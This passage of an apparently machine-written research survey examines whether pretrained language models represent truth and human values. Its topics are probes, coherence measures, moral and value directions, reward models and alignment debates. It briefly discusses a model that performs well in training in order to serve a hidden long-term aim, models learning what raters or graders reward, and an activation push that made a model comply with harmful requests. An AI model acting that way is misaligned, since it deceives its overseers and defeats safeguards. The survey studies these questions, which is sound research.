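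Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to combine many probes, in the hope that at least some tracked truth. They took 128 or 256 random directions or principal components and added them one at a time, reversing any that disagreed with the combination so far on more than half the examples. The second was to add correct labels from an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers. They either trained a probe on those labels and the CCS loss together, or gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy task. A probe that ranked a true statement above a false one 80% of the time received about seven times the weight of one that did so 60% of the time.

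Both remedies sometimes helped, but not reliably. Only the combined principal component methods tracked factual correctness on the political statements, and they still tracked toxicity on the online comments. Cluster normalisation made no appreciable difference to the professor problem. The easy labels may have helped so little because, as in supervised fine-tuning, examples count against a rival concept only if it would label them incorrectly. Statements about which number is larger have no political leaning and mention no professor, so they provide little evidence about either rival.

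### Coherence as a short description

A theory from January 2026 helps to explain both the successes and the failures. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, … as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

where the model gives the probabilities. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of all the answers together, so −χ is the number of bits needed to send them to someone who has the model. This is Voita and Titov's description length again, with the pretrained model in place of the probe. The most coherent answers are those with the shortest description.

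The answers that are most likely together can differ from the answers that are most likely one at a time. In an example by Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people have mayonnaise with both burgers and fries. Another 35% have mustard on burgers, but they are evenly split between ketchup and other sauces for fries. Mustard is therefore the likelier answer for burgers alone. But mayonnaise for both is the likelier pair, with a probability of 0.3 (1.74 bits to encode), compared with 0.175 (2.51 bits) for mustard with ketchup.

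ICM maximises a slightly different quantity, because it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. In the sun poems example, suppose a model gives 99.9% probability to "better" meaning well written and 0.1% to it meaning that the poem mentions the sun, and that either concept would determine every label. Under Qiu and colleagues' definition, labels based on the sun then need about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), and labels based on quality need almost none. Under ICM's score, both sets need zero bits, because the other labels always reveal which concept applies. The model's initial preference therefore affects ICM mainly through the path its search takes.

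Even the full description length favours the salient concept only up to a point. Spotting a word is easier than judging poetry, so later labels based on whether a poem mentions the sun might each take 0.1 fewer bits than labels based on quality. After about 100 poems, that difference would cancel quality's initial 10-bit advantage, and the sun would give the shorter description. A perfect search over enough data would then find whichever concept the model can apply most reliably, even if the prompt hardly suggests it. This may be why the search finds political leaning rather than factual correctness, since the wording of a statement often reveals its politics but not its accuracy.

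Qiu and colleagues prove that coherence can improve a worst-case guarantee of accuracy when some correct labels are available. With N correct labels, choosing answers that fit them well and are also coherent gives an accuracy of at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

with probability 1 − δ. Here G is about twice the number of bits that the correct answers cost under the model. The guarantee is therefore best for a model that finds the truth unsurprising. But it is loose. If the correct answers cost 100 bits, guaranteeing 90% accuracy with 95% confidence takes about 41,000 labels, and with no labels there is no guarantee at all. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model already contains the missing supervision, but this part of their argument is a conjecture.

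They also consider the objection that a coherent set of answers may be false, as in a conspiracy theory. They reply that a pretrained model knows enough to make most such sets improbable, but leave open whether it knows enough to determine a unique answer. The reply is plausible for conspiracy theories that contradict much of the training data, but it doesn't help with rival concepts such as political leaning, which the model also learns in pretraining.

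Too much coherence can also reduce accuracy. In one experiment with a one-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 25% to 46% at each run's best point, then fell to 36% by the end. Identifying the best point to stop would require correct answers.

### The circularity in calling a concept salient

Wen and colleagues write that ICM can elicit only salient concepts, and Canavan and colleagues infer from their results which features are salient. If the only evidence that a concept is salient is that a method found it, its salience can't explain why the method found it. Canavan and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, and testing it would require measuring salience before running the method, using a measure that could contradict the result.

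A concept's variance in the activations may explain why it comes out when there are no labels. But variance is too close to what CCS measures to explain what CCS finds, because CCS and the first principal component tend to give the same answers. ICM would be a better test of this explanation because it doesn't use activations.

Qiu and colleagues' theory suggests a more general measure. For the political statements in the stress test, a researcher could ask the model about correctness, show it the statements with their correctness labels one at a time, and add up the bits needed to encode each label. Repeating this with the political labels under the same prompt would show which concept has the shorter description. The comparison requires labels for both concepts but no search.

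Tracking how hard each successive label is to predict would also help separate salience from accessibility. The first few labels should be hard to predict if the prompt doesn't make the concept salient, and later ones should be easy if the model can apply the concept reliably once it has identified it. For the sun poems, the labels should be hard to predict at the start and very easy afterwards. Because the measure resembles ICM's own score, correctly predicting what ICM finds would be weak evidence for it. Predicting what CCS finds, or which concept a model adopts when fine-tuned on labels that fit both, would be much stronger evidence.

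Researchers can also change salience directly. With a model trained to follow instructions, Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before the methods followed it as clearly as they had with Chinchilla. If each repetition made labels based on her opinion easier to elicit, and the methods switched to her opinion once those labels became easier to elicit than the correct ones, salience would explain the switch rather than just be a name for it.

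This kind of measurement works only for rivals that someone has thought of and can label. Label-free methods are most useful where nobody has correct answers, so in those cases a method could find an unexpected rival instead of the truth without anyone noticing.

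## Evidence of human values and preferences in pretrained models

People constantly judge one another in writing, so a model that predicts text well should learn a great deal about human values. But "human values" can mean several things. Common moral judgements are those most people share, such as that stealing from a friend is wrong. General values, such as security or equality, are priorities that people weigh differently. Preferences determine which of two options a particular person or group would choose. A model could represent common morality very well and still have no information about what a given user wants.

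Two problems recur in this research. Many experiments use models already trained on human feedback, so the results don't show what models learn from pretraining alone. A probe for a value can also succeed by detecting something else. If it separates "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman", it may be detecting wrongdoing, the word "betrayed" or an unpleasant event.

### Early evidence on morality and wellbeing

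Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for morality in a version of BERT that produces one vector per sentence and had not been trained on human feedback. They put verbs for good, neutral and bad actions, such as "help" and "steal", into questions such as "Should I steal?". They then found the direction along which the resulting vectors varied most, called it the moral direction, and scored other phrases by their position along it.

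The scores correlated at 0.78 with the yes/no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online. On 966 pairs of statements from a dataset of everyday moral judgements, the direction identified the more acceptable statement 84% of the time. The scores depended on more than the verb, since "killing time" scored 0.4 and "killing people" −1.0. Some scores were far from people's opinions. For example, "eating meat" scored −0.6, while the online participants' answers gave it 0.8.

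When Schramowski and colleagues replaced their chosen verbs with random ones, the main direction correlated with people's answers moderately or not at all. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) describes the chosen verbs as having positive or negative connotations, so the direction might equally measure pleasantness. For example, "killing time" is both more morally acceptable and more pleasant than "killing people". The test with random verbs doesn't show whether the direction measures morality or pleasantness.

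Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, studied pleasantness on purpose. They used the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements. It contains about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios, which crowd workers ranked by how pleasant they would be for a typical American. Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, give the example of a new toothbrush whose bristles either feel soft or hurt the owner's gums. The method has four steps:

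1. Record a vector for each scenario from the model's last layer.
2. Without using labels, find the principal components of these vectors.
3. Keep only the top few components, and subtract one scenario's position on them from the other's.
4. Use labelled pairs to fit a weighted sum of these differences that predicts which scenario people find more pleasant.

With one component, the labels are used for little more than determining which end of it is pleasant. Yet a single component from text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors, was right 73.9% of the time, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large fine-tuned on the entire training set. A weighted sum of the top 10 to 50 components often matched the best results of the time, and the highest score was 81.8%, with 300 components.

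In principle, choosing the right end of one component takes very few labels. If the component ranks 73.9% of pairs correctly, a majority vote over 11 labelled pairs picks the right end about 96% of the time. Finding the component takes far more data, and required thousands of scenarios but no labels.

Larger models generally did better. Within a family, accuracy never fell as models grew when 300 components were used, but with only one component, some larger DeBERTa models did worse than smaller ones. Freire and colleagues trusted the 300-component trend more because results with fewer components depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

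They also acknowledged that their dataset provided a form of supervision. It was built to isolate pleasantness, so pleasantness was likely to be a leading source of variation. A general sentiment detector would also do well on examples such as a toothbrush that hurts. The study is therefore decent evidence that pleasantness was easy to read from the models of that period, but weak evidence about any broader idea of what is good for people.

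### Moral concepts in base models

Later studies can follow moral concepts through pretraining because the OLMo developers publish checkpoints. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained linear probes on 37 early checkpoints of a base model with about a billion parameters. The probes began to separate sentences like the ones about betraying and greeting after 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. By step 4,000, their accuracy was about 95%.

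These pairs differ in one loaded word, so Reblitz-Richardson also wrote 200 pairs that differ in milder words. In one, a girl lies to her parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" her brother. In another, a man gives his last loaf to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. Probes began to work on these pairs around step 5,000, later than on ordinary positive and negative sentiment (step 2,000). To check that the probes weren't memorising words, he trained them on three kinds of pair and tested them on a fourth, which shared almost no contrasting words with the others. They still worked. They also did better than a classifier that saw only which words were present and was right about 63% of the time.

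This control makes it unlikely that the probes relied only on particular words, but they may still have relied on sentiment. Protecting someone is more pleasant than humiliating them, so a sentiment detector would transfer between many of these pairs. The pair about the loaf is a better test because the kinder act contains the less pleasant word, "hungry". A separate score on pairs of that kind would help determine whether the probes detect more than sentiment.

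Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, tested whether base models distinguish kinds of morality by training separate probes for care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, the six categories of moral foundations theory in psychology. The average cosine between the probes' directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts built in the same way. If the six directions share one component equally, it makes up about a quarter of each direction's squared length, and the rest is specific to the category.

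The non-moral set rules out the possibility that the probes share a direction merely because each separates some topic from neutral text. But the shared component may be emotion, because sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more upsetting than their neutral counterparts. Reblitz-Richardson lists a control for emotion as the main one still missing. Each direction also comes from only 64 training sentences, in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

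There is good evidence that later training mostly adjusts these representations rather than creating them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found all five moral categories it tested in all seven of its base models, though its minimum standard for separability was low. It also reports that post-training strengthened some moral directions and weakened others. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) followed OLMo-3 through 25 stages of training. At step 1,000, the model's moral subspace already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with its fully pretrained form. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees, and later stages left it there. By contrast, the direction that controls whether the model refuses a request had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest precursor from pretraining. This suggests that pretraining supplies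 the moral representation and post-training largely builds the refusal behaviour that depends on it.

### Is it morality, or judgement in general?

In November 2026, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, published the most careful test so far of what these "moral" components respond to. They studied seven base models and the instruction-tuned version of each, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their examples were pairs of phrases, one better than the other by some standard:

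- In 80 moral pairs, the difference was moral, as between comforting and mocking a crying child.
- In 107 other normative pairs, it concerned prudence, manners, taste or evidence. For example, one might verify a surprising statistic before citing it, or simply trust it.
- In 40 descriptive pairs, a thing or situation was better or worse, and nobody's conduct was at issue.

Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers dropped those whose ratings didn't match the intended category. On a scale from 0 to 3, the remaining moral pairs had an average moral rating of 2.8, and the other normative pairs 0.2. Each phrase appeared in a prompt ending in either "is morally" or "is", so the researchers could separate the effect of the word "morally" from that of the content.

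They had already identified ten attention heads in each model that strongly affected its answers to moral prompts. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens.) To measure a head's effect on a new pair, they ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced the head's output with its output for the better phrase, and recorded how much the answer changed. If e_h is the effect of head h, its share is

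share_h = |e_h| / Σ|e|

where the sum covers all the model's heads. The division matters because almost every head had a larger raw effect on moral prompts than on the original neutral ones. Without it, nearly the whole network would have looked specialised for morality.

The ten heads were not specific to morality. They accounted for about as much of the effect on moral pairs as on the other normative pairs, with a ratio of 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. But the models did rely on these heads. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing them eliminated 37–39% of the difference between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads. The pattern was the same before and after instruction tuning.

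The heads may not be specific to judging conduct. Their share was about a fifth larger for normative pairs than for descriptive pairs about things. But when Liga and colleagues tried descriptive pairs in which something good or bad simply happened to a person, the share matched that for normative pairs when "morally" was absent. Much of what looked like moral judgement in these heads is therefore closer to a general distinction between good and bad where people are involved.

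Sparse autoencoders found directions that more clearly reflected vocabulary. In one 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 91 of these directions had seemed to separate moral prompts from neutral ones. The researchers then swapped the prompts' last words.

| Content of the prompt | Last word | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral | its own neutral ending | 0.001 |
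| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |

The activations followed the word "morally" much more than the subject of the prompt.

Still, the models did distinguish morality from other standards. After five example sentences, they completed "is a matter of" with the human raters' chosen standard 81–92% of the time. In seven of the eight smaller models tested, removing the direction for moral words or exchanging it with another weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2–11%, and affected other pairs less or not at all. Morality as a category is therefore accessible in these models, but it contributes only a little to their moral verdicts.

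A model asked for a rating can also confuse one kind of good with another. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 17 sentences about good and bad deeds and made versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. The correlation between ratings of morality and grammar was 0.05 for humans and 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to a similar sentence about funding clean water.

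The researchers considered whether the model was just reacting to unusual text, since both bad deeds and bad grammar are rare. When they chose sentences whose overall probability didn't vary with the number of errors, the correlation was still 0.40. Reversing the model's activations along its moral direction reduced the confusion.

However, although moral content affected grammar ratings, grammatical errors hardly affected moral ratings, which correlated at 0.97 with people's. If the moral direction measured approval of every kind, bad grammar should have lowered the moral ratings too. The grammar ratings show that a model can represent a value accurately and still mix it into its answers about something else. Cho and colleagues found this effect on grammar ratings in many open models but not in the closed ones they tested. Their activation experiments also used instruction-tuned models,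 so they don't show whether the effect comes from pretraining.

### General values

A person can value security more than freedom without being mistaken, so research on general values tests whether a model can recognise a value in a text and whether it can give that value more weight in a decision. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities for ten values, including equality, integrity, courage and rest, in six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. All six had been through post-training.

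For each of ten values, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. A model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o scored every word of the explanation from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind. The researchers trained linear probes to predict these scores from activations, and tested them on held-out explanations, stories about concrete events, and models' written analyses of such stories. In all three tests, the probe for each value scored texts about that value higher than texts about the other nine.

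The probes are unlikely to be detecting sentiment, because most of the ten values are positive and a sentiment detector would respond to all of the positive ones. Vocabulary is harder to rule out, because the instructions to GPT-4o required every relevant sentence to contain the name of the value. The stories didn't have to contain it, so the transfer to stories is evidence that the probes learned more than the name. The analyses are weaker evidence because their prompt specified the perspective of human values, which encourages the model to name the values it sees.

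Zhang and colleagues also added the probes' directions to the models' activations. This made the models more likely to classify an ambiguous story as related to the probed value and to choose an action that reflected it. One story described a scientist whose persistence came from ego rather than courage. Qwen3-8B initially classified the story as unrelated to courage. Adding the courage direction changed its answer to related, with the explanation that the text mentions courage. That explanation seems to reflect attention to the word more than a better understanding of the value.

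The decisions are better evidence. In one scenario, a student's foreign friend wants to discuss a conflict between their countries. Llama-3-8B originally chose to discuss both perspectives. After a push towards patriotism, it chose to steer the conversation towards shared interests and the good points of the student's own country, although neither option used the word "patriotism".

The pushes had no effect on whether the model judged an abstract explanation to be related to a value. A simple possible reason is that the model was already nearly certain about the abstract texts, whereas the researchers had selected stories about which it was undecided. If a push raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1, a probability of 50% rises to 73%, but 99.3% rises only to 99.7%. The researchers mention this reason in part, but they also suggest a less simple one, that abstract values may be stable anchors in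 the model.

The value a model expresses when prompted to hold it may not be the same as the one it expresses by default. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) compared the two in three instruction-tuned models, using the ten basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The models answered 26,334 real user questions, both without a system prompt and with one such as "You value Stimulation". GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed a given value, and its labels matched those of human annotators 92% of the time. The researchers then subtracted the average activations for answers that didn't express the value from the average for those that did. This gave an "intrinsic" vector for the answers without the prompt and a "prompted" vector for the answers with it.

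The table shows how much adding the vectors to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed its scores on Schwartz's questionnaire, averaged over ten values and five languages. "Unique part" means what is left of one vector after removing its overlap with the other.

| Vector | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free-form answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
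| Unique part of intrinsic | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Unique part of prompted | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted vector had a larger effect, and most of that effect remained without the overlap. In free-form answers, the two vectors were about equally effective. The difference on the questionnaire may therefore come more from following instructions about a questionnaire than from holding a value more strongly.

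Other tests support this. The difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors pointed in a similar direction for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.476. When Han and colleagues pushed activations along this common direction, the model expressed a value more if the prompt told it to hold that value and less if the prompt told it not to. The same push made the model comply with harmful requests when a system prompt encouraged it to, with success rates of up to 98% over repeated attempts. So a prompted value vector partly represents a general tendency to obey the prompt.

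Prompted vectors also favoured keywords. With the prompted vector for achievement, the model often wrote "achievement", "growth" and "goals", while the intrinsic vector led to "work", "project" and "high". The part the two vectors share is the best candidate for a representation of the value itself. In a plot of the shared parts for all ten values, related values lay close together, roughly as in Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle. This could still partly reflect vocabulary, since texts about related values tend to use similar words. Because developers had already trained all three models to follow instructions, the "intrinsic" values include whatever that training added.

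### Preferences and the rewards that represent them

The preferences of a group can be measured as choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility of an outcome x is a random quantity with average μ_x and variance σ_x², so that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

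where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time. Larger models made more consistent choices, and linear probes could predict the fitted utilities from activations.

These were mostly chat models already trained on human feedback, so the utilities may come largely from that training. Consistency is also weak evidence of values, because a model that ranked outcomes by how pleasant they sound would be perfectly consistent, and a probe could recover its ranking too. A forced choice also produces an answer even from a model with no preference. In the same year, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to questions about cultural values changed with the format of the question, which should not happen if the preferences are stable.

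Research on reward models provides evidence about base models. Developers make a reward model by retraining a language model on people's choices between pairs of replies, then use its scores for new replies to train a chatbot. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used ten leading reward models, each based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love".

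All these words are positive, so sentiment doesn't explain the difference. To check whether the models just favoured certain words, the researchers also asked them for the worst thing ever. The pattern reversed, as it should if the scores reflect values. It also reversed for words about care. But for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between Llama and Gemma went in the same direction for the best and the worst thing, so it may only reflect vocabulary.

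The pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, before any training on human feedback, showed the same split between achievement and relationships in the probabilities they assigned to 82 nouns. This is good evidence that some leanings of reward models come from pretraining, at least for one-word answers.

Christian and colleagues also showed how to recover a reward from two models' probabilities. In the standard theory of training on human feedback, a model that gives reply y to prompt x the probability π₁(y|x) becomes, after training on a reward r,

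π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where β determines how close training keeps the model to its starting point, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + a constant that depends only on x

One can therefore treat the difference between any two models as a reward. In practice, the raw log-ratio gives high scores to meaningless tokens. If one model gives such a token a probability of one in a million and the other one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9, although neither model is likely to write it. So the researchers multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. Among more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" then scored highest for the change from instruction-tuned Gemma to instruction-tuned Llama, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark.

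"Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size. But the formula used to compute these scores gives a reward for any two models, however they were made. The reward describes how the models' answers differ and doesn't show that either model is pursuing it.

### How much preference data it takes

To see how quickly people's choices override these leanings, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma on identical sets of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. The gap between the two narrowed with more data and was largely gone at about 100,000 comparisons. In a run on 77,000 comparisons from another source, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. A similar model based on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.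 Another team's reward models kept a large gap even after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

Learning a preference for love over freedom may take far fewer than 100,000 relevant examples, because most comparisons between chatbot replies have nothing to do with that choice. If one comparison in a thousand did, 100,000 comparisons would contain only 100 relevant ones. The number of examples that distinguish the rival concepts probably matters more than the size of the dataset, as with Lovering and colleagues' spurious-only rate.

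Widely shared preferences can be much easier to elicit. The search without labels described earlier matched crowd workers' labels on which replies are more helpful and harmless, although students in the weak-to-strong experiments recovered little of the performance gap on a similar task. Eliciting one person's preferences is a different problem, because neither the base model nor other people's labels determine what that person wants.

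A choice between two replies provides at most one bit of information, which sets a lower limit on the number of comparisons needed to learn a person's taste. If that taste is a weighted sum of 10 known directions, and each weight can take one of eight values (3 bits), identifying the weights takes at least 30 comparisons. If it could be any weighted sum of 4,096 activations, with the same eight values for each weight, it would take at least 12,288. Real comparisons provide less than one bit each, since people are inconsistent and many choices are predictable.

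Eliciting a person's preferences should take little data only if the model already represents the main ways in which people's tastes differ. In 2025, Luo and colleagues tried to find these by applying principal component analysis to the differences between a model's activations for preferred and rejected replies. They treated each component as a separate kind of preference, so a new user's choices only have to determine how much each component counts. This saves data if some combination of the components captures the user's taste. If none does, a few dozen choices can't reveal the missing direction, and the model's existing tendencies will probably decide the cases those choices leave open.

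## Whether the value concept elicited would be the intended one

Developers who train a model on human feedback hope that their labels will select the right concept from the values it already represents, but "human values" doesn't specify which concept they intend. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Some of these can differ even when someone books a flight. Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest ticket. She doesn't mean one with two nights in an airport, she usually pays extra to fly direct, and she would avoid the cheapest airline if she knew it was about to go bankrupt. On most trips her instructions, intentions and preferences may all lead to the same ticket, so a few hundred of her bookings might not show which of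 them an assistant had learned to follow.

### Why the concept might be easy to elicit

A model predicts human text better if it can work out what people want, such as what a complaining customer expected or what a betrayed character in a novel cares about. Values also appear in more varied contexts than almost any fact, and in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, variety made facts accessible from a person's name.

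Nobody has measured how often a value must appear in training text before a model represents it in an accessible form. The thresholds discussed earlier apply to factual relations. Values pervade text, which is a good reason to expect models to represent them, but a weaker reason to expect a few labels to elicit a particular one.

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, makes a more general argument by imagining a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The model would predict everything they do, so their values must be in it somewhere, but finding them would take a further rule for picking them out from the molecules. Finding the trees in a molecular simulation of a forest would also take such a rule. Yet real neural networks often have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees.

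Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a summary of whatever information about a thing still matters far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no difference to a distant observer, because the random motion of the air in between wipes out their effect. A model with limited capacity can't represent every detail, so it uses such summaries. Since the summaries depend more on the world than on the model, different models should learn similar ones.

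He argues that "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that values are part of the information it contains, much as branching patterns are part of the information in "tree". He put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems would develop a simple representation of human values at about 70%. If they did, he gave only a 10–20% chance that further training on human feedback would produce a system that uses this representation as its goal. The chance of both is therefore 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%.

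The probes described in the previous section support part of the first estimate, since moral concepts become readable early in pretraining. It is less certain that what holds for trees also holds for values. Wentworth later said he was more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that "human values" is one. A model could have clear concepts of friendship, pain and freedom without any single concept of how much each should count. Llama and Gemma seem to be an example, since both have concepts of love and freedom, but Christian and colleagues found that the two models weigh them differently.

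The argument also applies to concepts that developers don't want to elicit, such as approval. Whether other people approve of an action has effects far beyond the people involved, so approval is about as good a candidate for a natural abstraction as value is.

### Why it might be hard

The classic statement of the opposite view is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It describes an imaginary device that makes any outcome its owner specifies more likely. The owner's mother is inside a burning building. The owner can't describe the goal in English, so he specifies that his mother should get as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she may fall from a window and break her neck. Which rescue is best also depends on her health, her state of mind and the family dog, and he would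 have to add conditions endlessly to cover everything. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality, which has a finite but long description. Muehlhauser and Helm find support in psychology and neuroeconomics for the view that human values are complex. Their paper was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works.

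This complexity does not by itself make values hard to elicit. The essay is about specifying values from scratch, whereas elicitation can draw on a trained model. French grammar is also very complicated, but a short prompt can get a language model to write good French.

Yudkowsky's related claim that value is fragile is a more serious problem. Value is fragile if a system can get most of it right, leave out one part, and still produce a terrible outcome. Standard measures of elicitation can miss this because they average over typical cases. Suppose a model's readout of value is accurate for 999 plans in 1,000 and wildly overrates the other one. If the system considers 1,000 random plans and chooses the one with the highest score, it has a 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, chance of choosing an overrated plan. With 5,000 plans, the chance is over 99%. A readout can therefore do well on a benchmark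 and still be unsafe as a target for optimisation.

Disagreement between people is a separate difficulty, because their labels may not reflect a single concept. Suppose three raters rank three replies. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores fits all three majority preferences, so a reward model trained on them has to get at least one wrong. Gabriel responds to disagreement about values by looking for principles that treat people fairly and could win wide support. Such principles would be a different target from any rater's own values, and ordinary preference labels don't describe them.

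What people would want on reflection is even harder to find in text. A model can correct for simple mistakes of fact. If someone asks for the eight o'clock train without knowing that it is cancelled, the model can infer that they want to reach their destination. But if longer thought would change someone's values, and nobody has yet done that thinking, no text records the result. A model might be able to extrapolate from the many recorded cases of people changing their minds and the arguments that persuaded them, but no one would have correct labels to check its answers against.

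In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) writes that if he had to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each reach after idealised reflection, he would probably pick Claude's, though he considers it close. This is an informed but informal judgement about a model that had already been through extensive training, so it is weak evidence about what pretraining alone provides. Hubinger remains very worried about the alignment of future models.

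A model can't learn a person's private preferences from pretraining if that person has never written about them.

### Whether language models have answered the older argument

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4 should have made researchers at MIRI more optimistic. His argument concerns what MIRI called the value identification problem, the problem of specifying a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. MIRI's Nate Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Barnett points out that one can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good, and that its answers are nearly as reliable as an average person's. It also tends to do what people mean rather than what they literally say. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he accepts that the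 MIRI researchers never thought an advanced AI would fail to understand them.

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that getting a concept into an AI's predictive model is different from getting it into its preferences, and that only the second was ever supposed to be hard. In his view, the complexity of wishes matters because it means that what has to go into the preferences is complicated. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings would be useful if anyone could build the machine, but they don't bring it any closer. In May 2024 he added a note to his original essay saying that it had never been about what an AI could understand.

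Another critic objected that a very short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. Nobody thinks this solves much of the problem, the critic argued, so asking GPT-4 shouldn't either. Barnett's defenders answered that a person on the phone would be slower than the AI and would lack most of the context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. That answer is reasonable, but it assumes that someone can connect the system's decisions to the language model's judgement in a way that still works under heavy optimisation. The example with 1,000 plans shows why this is difficult, because asking a model about ordinary outcomes doesn't test its judgement of the rare ones it overrates.

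A commenter raised a more difficult question for Yudkowsky by asking how anyone knows that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Training a model to predict text doesn't determine how it produces its choices internally. Unless "caring" just means whatever current systems lack, there has to be some test for it that a system could pass.

Barnett seems right that values are much more accessible than one might have expected from the older writing, although GPT-4 was trained on human feedback, so it isn't evidence about a base model. His argument doesn't show that training a system on human labels would make it act on the same concept it reports when asked. The small model that ranked inferences correctly by validity but answered YES to all of them is a simple case in which the two differed.

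### Rivals that fit the same labels

The labels in human feedback record which reply a rater preferred, so they fit the concept "a rater would approve of this reply" as well as "this reply is better". Most good replies are also conventional, so "this is what people usually say here" fits most of the labels too. When an automatic grader gives the scores, "this is what the grader rewards" fits all of them. The tests with the professor's agreement showed that a competing concept of this kind can lead a method away from the correct answer even in school mathematics.

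Better models don't automatically help, for a reason given in another reply to Barnett. As a model learns more about the world, it takes less information to specify anything the model represents, including both human values and the other goals that fit the training data. So what matters is how simple the intended goal is relative to those alternatives. This is close to Lovering and colleagues' finding that relative extractability predicts which feature a model adopts in fine-tuning. Behavioural labels also can't exclude a large family of these alternatives, according to the same reply. A model with almost any long-term aim might perform well in training simply because it predicts that doing so will serve that aim later.

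The following numbers are invented to illustrate how mistakes in the labels affect this competition. Suppose that raters compare 10,000 pairs of replies, and that in 200 of them their choice departs from real quality. A description of the labels based on real quality then has to list these exceptions. Since they make up 2% of the comparisons, an efficient code spends log₂(1/0.02) bits on each exception and log₂(1/0.98) on each of the others:

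200 × 5.644 + 9,800 × 0.02915 ≈ 1,414 bits

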